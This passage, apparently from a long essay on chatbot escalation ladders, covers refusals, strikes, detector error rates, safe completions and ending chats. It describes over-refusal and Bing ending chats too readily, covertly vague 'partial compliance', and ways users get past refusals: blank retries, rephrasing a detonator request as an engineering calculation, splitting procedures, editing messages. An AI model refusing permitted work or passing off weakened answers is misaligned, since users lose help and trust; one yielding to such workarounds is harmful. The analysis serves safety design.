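| 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 105 |

Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, and some requests fail no matter how often users try. But retrying without rewording can work, because models choose their words partly at random. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied public logs of conversations with 15 models and found identical prompts that the same model had refused in one conversation and answered in another. In the logs for one version of GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages that users sent straight after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model generate a new reply, and in a spot check the model frequently produced what it had just refused.

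After Claude ends a chat, the user can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there, whereas a suspended Roblox player needs another account to keep playing. Steps that apply to a single conversation are therefore weak sanctions unless the company also counts the conversations that ended this way, as OpenAI plans to do.

Unless the service has a memory feature or passes on a record of earlier chats, the model sees only the current conversation and will treat a tenth attempt as the first. The company can count attempts outside the model or give the model some of the history. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans a version of the second option, in which ChatGPT will be more cautious with information a person could misuse if their recent chats show warning signs of violence.

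Usually no other user sees a conversation with an AI, so nobody will report an insult or a harmful request. The company therefore has to rely on automatic detectors far more than a social network does, which makes the detectors' error rates more important.

### When to skip steps

Platforms skip steps for the worst offences, just as employers dismiss people without a warning for violence. According to *Counting strikes*, Meta may disable an account after a single post if the violation is severe enough, such as content that sexually exploits children.

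A chatbot company should skip the warning when the harm could be grave and the user has made a harmful aim clear. Someone who asks how to release a nerve agent in a named railway station has shown such an aim, unlike a student who asks why nerve agents are so deadly. A warning would mainly teach that first user to hide the purpose next time. The company can pause the account at once while someone reads the conversation. Abusive conduct alone rarely justifies skipping a step, because an insult to a model injures nobody outside the chat.

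The model should never disengage from a person in crisis. Someone who is suicidal may swear at the model, ask repeatedly about lethal doses and ignore every redirection. A system that simply counts violations would treat this person as a serious repeat offender. The model should keep refusing to give the doses, but neither the model nor an automatic filter should end the chat. Anthropic tells Claude not to end chats when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training the model to calm such conversations and guide people towards professional care.

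People can exploit this exception by pretending to be suicidal, but the damage is limited because the model still withholds the harmful answer. Ending the conversation with someone who really is suicidal could lead to their death, so the company should apply the exception even when the signs are weak. It should also delay any account suspension, since that would also end the conversation. If the person threatens someone else, staff can contact the police while the model keeps talking to them.

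### What counts as a repeat

A repeat can mean the same words or the same aim, in one conversation or across several. Software can match words easily, but this method misses people who rephrase and can count a widely shared text as one person's persistence. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, collected on a site where people tested and compared models. Of the messages flagged by its word-based detector, 37% exactly duplicated an earlier flagged message. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, accounted for 6,403 flags but only 2,199 distinct texts. The dataset does not identify users, so many of the copies may have come from different people pasting the same prompt.

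Repeats are better counted by the user's aim than by the wording of the request. A user who asks how to read an ex-partner's messages, then asks for the same thing as a scene in a novel, still has the same aim. Repeats are harder to identify when a user splits a forbidden procedure into questions that each look harmless. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that most safety filters miss this because they judge each exchange separately. They propose a score for the whole conversation that rises as the topic drifts from its starting point, as sensitive details accumulate and as the model refuses less often.

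Some detectors seem to do this well. On a test that used human-written attacks, Mishra and colleagues' detector ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 92% of the time, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 3 and 99.7% for Qwen3Guard, two existing filters. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different datasets, so a detector could score well by recognising differences in style. The researchers found a more obvious flaw in another comparison, where counting messages was enough for a perfect score because every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had a single message. A ladder that treats long conversations as dangerous has the same flaw.

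An innocent-looking question can also serve the aim of an earlier harmful request. A question about train times is harmless in itself, but not after a request for help with attacking a station. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models stay cautious when a conversation opens with an openly harmful request and moves on to neutral questions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that emerges gradually.

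A harmful request can count as a repeat if the same account pursues the same forbidden aim after a refusal or warning has made the rule clear. Abuse can count as a repeat if the user is cruel again after the model has asked them to stop. The model can apply either definition within one conversation because it can read the earlier messages. Across conversations, the company needs a record. Storing the type of violation, its severity and the date would reveal less about the user than storing whole conversations, although staff need the text until any review or appeal ends.

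### Why persistence is weak evidence of bad intent

Wrongly refused users also try again. A language model classified 3,046 messages that users in Kireyev's logs sent after a refusal. Of the non-blank messages, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics such as manipulation or a made-up persona. When the model had complied, only 6.5% of follow-ups used jailbreak tactics. These figures exclude users who left after the refusal, and the logs don't show how many of those who stayed had a harmful aim.

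An example shows how little a retry may reveal. Suppose 1,000 refused users send another message, and 300 of them want something harmful:

| | Harmless users | Harmful users | Share who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who send another message | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Retry or rephrase | 385 | 195 | 34% |
| Use jailbreak tactics | 70 | 130 | 65% |

The totals for retries and jailbreaks match Kireyev's percentages, but the split between harmless and harmful users is invented. If both groups retry at similar rates, a retry barely changes the probability that a user has a harmful aim. Jailbreak tactics are much stronger evidence in this example, but about a third of the people who use them are harmless, perhaps curious or testing the model.

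Follow-ups can also correct the model's mistake. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated 5,970 conversations with harmless users whose first request looked harmful. For example, one user who was studying marketing asked how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. The simulated users then explained themselves, rephrased, complained or just said something like "I see". In their first replies, the 14 models gave 11–38% of the harmless information the user needed. By the end, they had given 37–75% when users explained their purpose and 15–50% when they didn't. A ladder that adds a strike for every follow-up would punish people for clearing up a misunderstanding.

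Explanations also made harmful replies more common. The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose by four percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with the first reply alone. Part of the rise occurred because longer conversations offer more chances for a harmful reply. Zheng and colleagues' statistical model found that a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation, so their conclusion that an initial flat refusal gives no lasting safety advantage is too strong.

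All the simulated users were harmless, so the study can't show whether models can tell an honest explanation from a lie. An explanation should change a model's estimate of what the user probably wants, but the model should still withhold anything that would be dangerous if the explanation were false. For example, it can teach the marketing student how parody accounts work without providing a method for deceiving a celebrity's fans.

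Longer conversations can produce more wrongful refusals too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested models for exaggerated caution on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each and found that refusals became more common as the conversation went on. It attributes this to models losing track of the context and accumulating errors. A simple count of refusals would therefore rise faster for people who have long conversations, even if their requests were no more harmful.

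Anger after a refusal is also ambiguous. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals by 16 models were strongly moralising, and warns that this may leave users feeling shamed or provoked. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message roughly doubled after a refusal, even after they accounted for conversation length and some other features. This doesn't prove that refusals provoke people, because someone who asks for violent or sexual content may be more hostile anyway.

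In Zeng and colleagues' data, jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, which suggests preparation. Insults, threats and swearing became more common later, which looks like growing frustration. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, they appeared in 0.5% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. However, the word list behind these figures was unreliable. Only 30% of the messages it flagged as insults, and 12% of those it flagged for profanity, were actually hostile to the model.

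### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is abusive, and a detector catches 95% of abusive conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 abusive ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be right.

Waiting for a second flag helps most when the detector's errors are independent. Suppose each conversation comes from a different user, and every flagged user has another conversation of the same kind. With independent errors, the detector will flag about 90 of the 95 abusive users again and only 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so about 90% of the users with two flags are abusive. But errors often repeat for the same user, as with the crime novelist. If half of the false flags recur, about 500 harmless users get a second flag, and only about 15% of the users with two flags are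 abusive.

Each flag multiplies the odds of abuse by the detector's catch rate divided by its false positive rate. With a 95% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate, an independent flag multiplies the odds by 95. If half of the false flags recur, the false positive rate for a second flag is 50%, so that flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9. At that rate, abuse becomes more likely than not only after five flags.

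The result also depends on how common the conduct is:

| Abusive conversations | One flag | Two independent flags | Two flags, if half of false flags recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 47% | 2% |

A company can't copy the figures in the first column from another service. Zeng and colleagues found harassment in 0.5% of conversations with one model and 7.2% with another, mostly because the models attracted different users. They estimate that users mistreated the model in 0.9% of all their messages, but the users they studied were often testing its limits, so the figure for an ordinary chatbot could be much lower.

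Combining two different detectors helps less in practice than it would if they were independent. Zeng and colleagues compared a list of hostile phrases with a classifier that detects harassing or hateful content. Of the messages that only the classifier flagged, 8% were hostile towards the model, because people often wanted it to write something hateful about others. Of the messages that both detectors flagged, 35% were hostile towards the model. Zeng and colleagues present this as a fourfold improvement, but the 8% excludes the classifier's flags that the phrase list confirmed. About 13% of all the classifier's flags were right, so agreement improved its accuracy by a factor of less than three. The phrase list alone was right about 40% of the time, though by a broader standard that included jailbreaks.

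A detector's overall accuracy score can hide this problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on finding employees who posed a threat to a simulated company. Two models got the same score on a standard measure of accuracy, but one flagged three people, with a false positive rate of 2%, and the other flagged 41, with a rate of 81%. A chatbot company that buys a detector should ask for its false positive rate on ordinary conversations and the share of false flags that recur for the same user.

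Whether a flag justifies a step depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the probability that the user broke the rule, *B* the benefit of sanctioning someone who did, and *C* the cost to someone who did not, the step is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

When 9% of flags are right, the benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be more than ten times the harm of acting on a wrong one. A polite warning may pass that test because it does an innocent user so little harm, but closing the account usually won't. When 90% of flags are right, the benefit only has to exceed about a ninth of the harm.

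Grave harms are rarer, so flags for them are usually wrong more often. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a planned attack, about 105 flags are false for every one that is right. Closing all 106 accounts might not prevent the attack, as Tumbler Ridge showed, though preventing a killing would be worth more than the 105 accounts lost by mistake. For a grave harm, the company can skip the warnings, but it should still have someone read the 106 conversations and act on the one that involves an attack.

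### Counting strikes and letting them expire

A simple counter treats every violation alike. Xbox (2023) introduced a strike system for its gaming network, modelled on penalty points for drivers, in which more serious violations bring more strikes. A player with two strikes is suspended for one day, and a player with four is suspended for seven. A player with eight strikes loses social features such as messaging and multiplayer games for a year.

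A chatbot company could give 1 strike for asking again for fake reviews, 2 for asking again for help with spying on someone, and 8 for seeking help with a planned killing. If it suspended accounts at 4 strikes and closed them at 8, four repeats about fake reviews or two about spying would bring a suspension. A request for help with a planned killing would lead straight to closure, subject to review, so the company would not need a separate rule for skipping steps. These weights are based on judgement rather than evidence. Xbox reports that only a third of the players it suspended in 2022 received a second suspension, and infers that people learn from the first. That figure predates its strike system and, like the French notice counts, has no comparison group.

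Users should get a new strike only after they have had a chance to respond to the last one. If Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user about each, it may count them as a single strike. Likewise, six rephrasings of a request in ten minutes should count as one strike if the user saw no warning in between.

Strikes also need to expire. They last 90 days on YouTube, six months on Xbox and a year on Facebook. YouTube may terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Expiry rewards people who improve and stops false strikes from piling up. The average number of active false strikes on an account is the number it gets each month multiplied by how many months each one lasts. If a harmless user has 100 conversations a month, a detector wrongly flags 1% of them and every flag becomes a strike, the user would have an average of three active strikes under a 90-day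 limit, six under a six-month limit and twelve under a one-year limit.

Under the 90-day rule, the harmless user would have at least three strikes about 58% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. For someone with ten conversations a month, the figure is 0.4%. If strikes are counted without adjusting for usage, the harmless users who are penalized will therefore mostly be heavy users. Dividing strikes by the number of conversations would correct for this, but a user with a harmful aim could then lower their rate by adding harmless conversations.

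A better solution is to count confirmed violations instead of flags. Xbox adds strikes only after its safety team reviews a report, and removes them if an appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that triggering an automatic block is not in itself a sign of a violation. If a review threw out 95% of the false flags, the heavy user's chance of having three active strikes would fall from 58% to about 0.05%. If a company can't review every case, it can allow more strikes before it restricts anyone. Bickert (2023) gives this reason in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* for moving away from quick restrictions on minor violations, and concedes that Meta doesn't always get it right.

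How long a strike should last depends on the conduct. If strikes last only 30 days, someone can ask for weapon instructions every 31 days and never have more than one violation on record. Meta gives no strike for most violations posted more than 90 days earlier, but goes back up to four years for more severe ones. A chatbot company could apply the same principle to its two counters. Strikes for insults can expire within weeks, because the anger behind them usually passes, while a serious attempt to get help with hurting someone should stay on record much longer.

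## Writing the first steps: refusal, redirection and warning

The first steps of a ladder consist of what the model writes back. Suppose a user asks how to follow his former girlfriend's phone without her knowing. The model has six kinds of reply available:

| Reply | Example | What it is for | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I can't help you track her phone." | Withholding the answer | Gives an honest user nothing to do except argue or rephrase |
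| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because it would let you follow her without her consent." | Telling someone the rule | Becomes a lecture, or shows the user which words to change |
| Partial help | To someone who only asked how tracking apps work: "They send the phone's location to another device. I won't go into hiding one." | Serving harmless people who ask an ambiguous question | Gets so vague that the user asks again, or leaks the rest over several replies |
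| Redirection | "If you need to get your things back, I can help you write to her." | Meeting the need behind the request | Guesses the wrong need |
| Stated limit | "I won't help with this however you put it." | Ending the haggling over wording | Loses its force if a later rephrasing works |
| Warning | "If you ask again, this chat will close." | Announcing the next step | Nothing happens when the user asks again |

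A first reply should usually contain a refusal, a reason and a redirection, which fit into two sentences. If a model starts with a blunt refusal and saves its useful suggestions for the third attempt, honest users have to ask three times to get them. Stating a limit and giving a warning only make sense once someone has repeated the request.

### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to judge what a user seemed to want, and then either answer in full or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show that users could get around a refusal just by rewording the request. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained the old way, for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 refused when the request began with "tell me how to light" the charge, but answered in full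 when a request for the same facts was phrased as an engineering calculation.

The replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is the safe completion. Training now focuses on whether the reply is safe, and the model learns to choose between three responses. It answers harmless questions directly, gives general guidance without working details when a topic is restricted, and otherwise declines politely with a brief reason and an alternative. During training, each reply to a safety-related request earns a reward (r) equal to its helpfulness (h) times its safety (s), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

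r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good alternative. With invented scores, four replies to a dangerous request might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

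The formula strongly rewards the model for redirecting instead of just refusing. But as the last row shows, a borderline violation can score higher than a safe redirection if it is helpful enough. This may be why, in a controlled comparison, the new training made replies to malicious requests about wrongdoing slightly less safe. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

That comparison used about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT and two models that differed only in their safety training. The new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. But on that scale a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model that replaces bare refusals with redirections gains a point or two by definition.

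The human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. They compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts and found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new training.

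All these tests graded single replies, so they don't show whether a user who gets a safe completion gives up or asks again. Users can also exploit partial help by splitting a forbidden procedure into harmless-looking questions, so the model has to consider how much of the procedure the user would have in total after its next reply.

The approach makes an exception for people who state a harmful aim. Under OpenAI's policy, the model should courteously decline to help someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. The user who wants to secretly follow his ex-girlfriend has also stated his aim, so he should not get even an overview of how tracking apps work.

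### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec contains OpenAI's published instructions to its models. The October 2025 version tells them to refuse anyone who states an illicit purpose, and to do so without judging, condescending to or shaming the person (OpenAI, 2025). For example, if a user wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, the model should not calculate it, even though the formula is in any school textbook. It also should not decline to help with the bomb and then give the volume of "just a sphere". OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

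In other examples, the assistant redirects the user. When a user has run out of ways to taunt a gay classmate, it offers jokes that don't put anyone down. When a user writes "I want to shoot someone", it suggests talking to somebody they trust or seeking professional support. OpenAI marks a bare "I can't help with that" as a minor fault in the second case, because the user has not yet made a request and may need help.

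The same version forbids the model to ask about users' intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. An honest answer would help, but a dishonest user can work out exactly what to deny from a question like "Do you plan to build it?" The model can get most of the benefit without asking, by offering to help with the legitimate version of the request. For example, it can say "If you've lost your own phone, I can help you find it," which helps an honest user without giving a stalker anything useful.

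OpenAI has since announced a revised Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that groups the guidance under five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The revision also explains how the model should use earlier conversation and stored memories to judge what someone wants, which matters when a user repeats a request but leaves out an incriminating detail.

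Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. But OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The tone of a reply now depends more on the model's judgement, so a company that takes this approach has to test for lecturing rather than rely on a written rule to prevent it. Written rules never guaranteed compliance anyway, since OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow the document.

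Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and plays a large part in its training. Mowshowitz quotes its passage on declining requests in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent, but it must be open about not helping and must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. Anthropic calls a model that declines in this way a "transparent conscientious objector".

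The two companies' rules work well together in an escalation ladder. Repeating a request counts as persisting after a refusal only if the user knows the model refused, and an honest user is less likely to get angry if the model refuses without accusing them.

### How people react to different refusals

The largest experiment on refusal styles seems to favour the kind of reply that Anthropic rules out. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies. Before each reply, they read an innocent-sounding question and imagined having a particular motive for asking it. For example, they might ask for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. Each reply was in one of five styles, and participants rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency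 and frustration.

People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Among the refusals, partial compliance did best and a bare "I can't answer that" did worst. Partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and other positive qualities less than half as much as the bare refusal did. Refusals with a reason and redirections fell in between, and those with a reason did slightly better than redirections, especially on transparency.

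The researchers conclude that the optimal strategy is partial compliance, which they define as a reply that appears cooperative but stays deliberately vague and never mentions refusing. Some participants may have preferred it because they didn't notice that they had been turned down. In real use, they would find out when they tried to act on the answer, and would then ask again. It would be unfair to give them a strike for repeating a request when they hadn't been told it was refused.

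An AI could give partial help openly by providing the general information and stating what it has left out. The nearest style in the experiment was redirection, in which the AI openly declines before offering something related, and people rated it lower. Honesty may therefore lose a company some goodwill, but an escalation ladder can't work without it.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate how much people dislike bare refusals. The questions sounded harmless, and a model that refuses to tell classic jokes looks broken. Someone who asks how to stalk an ex-girlfriend is unlikely to be as surprised by a refusal. Participants were also role-playing a single exchange, so the ratings measure how a reply made them feel, not whether they would have rephrased the request, given up or gone to another model.

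Zheng and colleagues also argue that developers should put less effort into detecting intent and more into writing thoughtful refusals. That follows only if the goal is to please users, and users with harmful motives reacted worst to being refused. They note that accurate detection still adds value because it directs refusals at the right people.

One study found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance, and that the automatic graders developers use in training often ranked it last among the types of refusal. The study treats this low ranking as a fault in the graders, but the ranking may be justified if partial compliance means a vague answer passed off as a real one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for steering models' replies that has a more promising goal, which is to keep the refusal and add an explanation and constructive help.

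### Reasons, limits and warnings

When the model gives a reason for refusing, it should name the harm, because the harm stays the same however the user words the request. "It would let you follow her without her consent" applies whether the user asks about an app, a hidden tag or a scene in a novel. Saying "I can't answer because you said she doesn't know" instead encourages the user to remove that detail and try again. On dangerous technical subjects, even an accurate reason can reveal too much, for instance by confirming which ingredient matters. The model should then decline without explaining, as Anthropic allows Claude to do.

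A refusal needs only one sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models tend to moralise when they refuse. A paragraph about privacy law and respect for women will not persuade a stalker, and it will annoy a novelist, who then sends an angry message that may count as abuse under the ladder.

A stated limit is a notice to the user that no rewording will get the model to help with a subject, though the conversation can continue. It is the mildest form of disengagement. It saves honest users from wasting time on new wordings, and it makes a repeat easier to identify because nobody can claim to have misunderstood. But the notice has to be true. If the next wording works, the user learns to ignore every later limit too. A company whose model still complies with one rephrasing in twenty should improve its refusals before adding stated limits.

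A warning needs to tell the user what to stop doing, what will happen if they continue, and what they can still do. It does not need to be frightening. In the Twitter experiment described earlier, messages that stressed how much a suspension would hurt had no statistically clear effect.

The model should warn users only about consequences that will happen. It usually has no access to an account's strike count or to whether staff will review a case, so "your account will be suspended" would be a guess. The company's system should issue warnings about the account, in fixed wording. If the model can end the chat, it can warn the user that it may do so.

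### A conversation in four turns

The table follows the user who wants to track his former girlfriend's phone. He gets four chances to stop. As he persists, the good replies offer less help and state the limit more firmly.

| What the user does | A good reply | A bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to see where her phone is without her knowing | "I can't help you follow her without her consent. If there's something you need to sort out with her, like returning keys, I can help you write a message." | "That is stalking. You should be ashamed of yourself, and it's no wonder she left." |
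| Says it's for a novel, and asks for the exact steps the character takes on her phone | "I can write the scene, including how he talks himself into it and how she finds out. I'll leave out steps that would work on a real phone." | "I can't, because you mentioned your ex earlier. Otherwise fiction would be fine." |
| Drops the novel and asks which tracking apps stay hidden | "That's still a way to follow her secretly, and I won't help with it however you ask. We can talk about the break-up if you'd like." | "It depends on the phone. Some apps are more noticeable than others." |
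| Calls the model useless and demands the name of an app | "If you ask again for a way to track her secretly, I'll end this chat. You can start a new one about something else." | "I have reported you to the police, and your account will be deleted." |

The first bad reply lectures and offers nothing, so the user can only defend himself. The second tells him how to get what he asked for by opening a new chat and leaving out the ex-girlfriend. The good reply accepts that the novel may be real and offers a scene about being found out instead of working instructions. That scene doesn't help a stalker, and a writer loses very little because readers don't need instructions that work.

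The third bad reply is partial compliance, because it contains no refusal and practically asks him which phone she has. The good reply points out that he still has the same aim, which shows him that changing the story hasn't worked. It also offers less than before, because he has already ignored two suggestions and a third list of alternatives would read like bargaining.

By the fourth message he is insulting the model too, but the good reply warns him only about the request. If he had called the model useless because it got a recipe wrong, he would not deserve a warning. The bad reply makes threats that the model cannot carry out. OpenAI rejected a similar claim even in a sympathetic case, where the model tells a frightened user that it is calling the police for them. If he asks a fifth time, the chat should close as promised.

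### When the user gives a legitimate reason

The conversation could have gone differently after the first refusal, because people who sound like stalkers sometimes have a good explanation. Each of these would change the reply:

| Explanation | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| The phone is his own, and he left it in her car | Explain how to find it with the phone maker's official service, through his own account |
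| She sent him a message saying she wants to die, and she isn't answering | Tell him to call the emergency services now and pass on the message and where she might be, and to contact anyone who lives near her |
| They had agreed to share locations while handing over their child, and the sharing has stopped | Help him write to her and ask her to switch it back on |
| He has mixed up the question, and thinks that she is tracking him | Explain how to check who can see his location, which devices are signed in to his account and whether his phone has unfamiliar apps |

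The model doesn't have to work out whether he is telling the truth, because each of these replies is safe, or nearly so, even if he is lying. If he invents an emergency, the model advises him to call the police, who can check on her without telling him where she is. None of the replies includes instructions for secret tracking, because none of his explanations requires it.

The last case is the least comfortable because a stalker could use advice on finding a tracker to learn where people look for one. The advice is still worth giving, since people being followed need it much more than their followers do, and many of them will be asking in a hurry. The model should add that removing a tracker may alert whoever installed it, and that a domestic violence organisation can help plan what to do first.

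An explanation is less believable when a user gives it after three attempts and a failed claim that the request was for a novel than when they give it immediately. The reply can be the same either way, but the timing affects the user's record. An early explanation may show that the first refusal was a misunderstanding, in which case it should not count towards a strike, but a late one doesn't cancel the attempts before it.

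### Replying to abuse

Insults need different first steps, because they often come without any request to refuse. Researchers first studied how to respond to them with voice assistants. In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser compared how conversational systems replied to sexual harassment. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Systems trained on example conversations sometimes responded aggressively or gave replies that could be read as flirting.

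The two researchers then asked crowdworkers to judge such replies in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019). Polite refusals consistently scored well, while opinions on other strategies varied with the judge's age and the severity of the abuse. The crowdworkers were onlookers, though, and a reply they find appropriate may have no effect on the person who sent the insult.

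Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Molefi and Mun Yong Yi came closer to measuring that effect in *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020). They had 98 people direct insults, threats or swearing at three voice agents. One avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. People felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent than after talking to the other two. This is a fairly weak reason to prefer a calm and understanding reply, since the participants were abusive because the experiment called for it, and the researchers measured feelings instead of whether anyone stopped.

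Empathy might work in real use because much of the abuse probably comes from people who are frustrated with the model's answers. In Zeng and colleagues' more recent chat logs, hostility rose after refusals and over long conversations. For frustrated users, the best reply fixes the problem. If someone writes "you idiot, that's the third time you've broken my spreadsheet", the model should apologise for the error and correct the formula. It doesn't need to mention the insult.

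A model that replied "that really hurt me" would be claiming something nobody knows to be true in order to manage a customer. The result about guilt makes such a reply tempting to designers, because it might make people feel even guiltier. Counterattacking is no better, since it made people angrier in the experiment. In 2025, OpenAI also told its models to avoid gratuitous abuse unless the user asks for it, for example by requesting a roast.

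When a user keeps being cruel and there is no problem to fix, the model follows a short sequence. It first ignores the insult and answers the rest of the message. If the next messages contain only insults, it plainly asks the user once to stop and offers to carry on with the task. If the cruelty continues, it says that it will end the conversation. Throughout, it still answers harmless requests properly, because the user's rudeness doesn't make the answers dangerous.

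## Ending a conversation

A warning that the chat will close is empty unless the model can close it. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability. They end a chat by using a tool, which is a function the model can run. The user then sees a notice that Claude has ended the chat.

### How Claude ends a chat

Anthropic lets Claude use a tool to end a chat when redirection has repeatedly failed or when the user asks it to. According to Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, the instructions Opus 4 received with the tool required it to explicitly warn the user first. If the user had asked to end the chat, the model also had to check that they knew this was permanent.

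Ending a conversation closes only that conversation. The user can still start a new chat or edit an earlier message in the closed one. Anthropic allows such edits so that people don't lose important long-running conversations.

Editing earlier messages protects people whose chats Claude ends by mistake, but it also helps people who are after a harmful answer. Suppose a user spends 20 messages on a story meant to coax bomb instructions out of Claude, and Claude ends the chat at the twenty-first. The user can edit message 20 and try another twist instead of rebuilding the story in a new chat. A company could prevent this by allowing edits only to messages sent before the first refused request. Someone who had been drafting a thesis in the same chat would still have that work. The limit isn't necessary when a chat ends over insults, because the user isn't trying to extract an answer.

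The exception for users at imminent risk of harming themselves or others is hard to apply when the danger is to others. Anthropic's examples of requests that Claude was averse to in testing include requests for information that would enable large-scale violence, and a person who asks for that may well be about to harm others. The tool's instructions, as Ensign and colleagues summarize them, are broader and exclude all cases of potential "violent harm". OpenAI, by contrast, plans to end conversations automatically when people seem to be fixating on violence. Anthropic's choice is better if the model refuses reliably, because continuing the conversation then provides no dangerous information and might calm the person down. If the model is unreliable, each further message gives the person another chance to get the information.

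According to Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, quoted in *sticks and stones and chatbots* (Davies, 2026), Claude models in general can end conversations on Claude.ai, the main chat service, and in Claude Code, a programming tool. Companies that build their own products on Claude can add something similar. Ensign and colleagues mention Auren/Seren, a subscription app for personal growth, where the model can block a user permanently or for a period it chooses. Permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the app's terms.

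Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice that Claude can end chats. Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that the company had published no figures on how often this happens, so outsiders can't check the claim. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter who tried to trigger an ending in 2025, but Claude kept chatting. A single trial is weak evidence, though it is consistent with a feature meant for extreme cases.

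### Bing's early chat endings

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot could end conversations. According to Ensign and colleagues, an automatic classifier triggered some endings, and the chatbot also had instructions to stop responding when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that it ended chats too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output.

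Bing's instruction described the mood of a conversation instead of anything the user had done. Someone who writes for the third time that a train timetable is wrong creates tension, but may be right. Much hostility toward chatbots probably comes from frustration, so a trigger like Bing's will often cut off people the chatbot has failed, who most need a better answer.

### How often models choose to leave

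Ensign and colleagues gave models the option to leave and counted how often they took it. They compared three methods:

- **A tool**, as in Claude.
- **A set phrase** that ends the conversation when the model writes it.
- **A question** that the researchers temporarily inserted into the conversation, asking whether the model wanted to leave.

One study replayed real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. At every user message, one of three freely available models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B or GLM-4 32B) took over and could leave the conversation. The models left 0.28–32% of conversations, depending on the model, method and collection.

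These raw rates are probably too high for two reasons. About 22% of the departures that the question method recorded were false positives. The earlier replies in each conversation also came from a different model, which made leaving up to four times as common, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand. After correcting for both, they estimate that models would leave 0.06–7% of real conversations. Some of the true rates may be higher, because the fourfold correction is based on the largest increase they saw.

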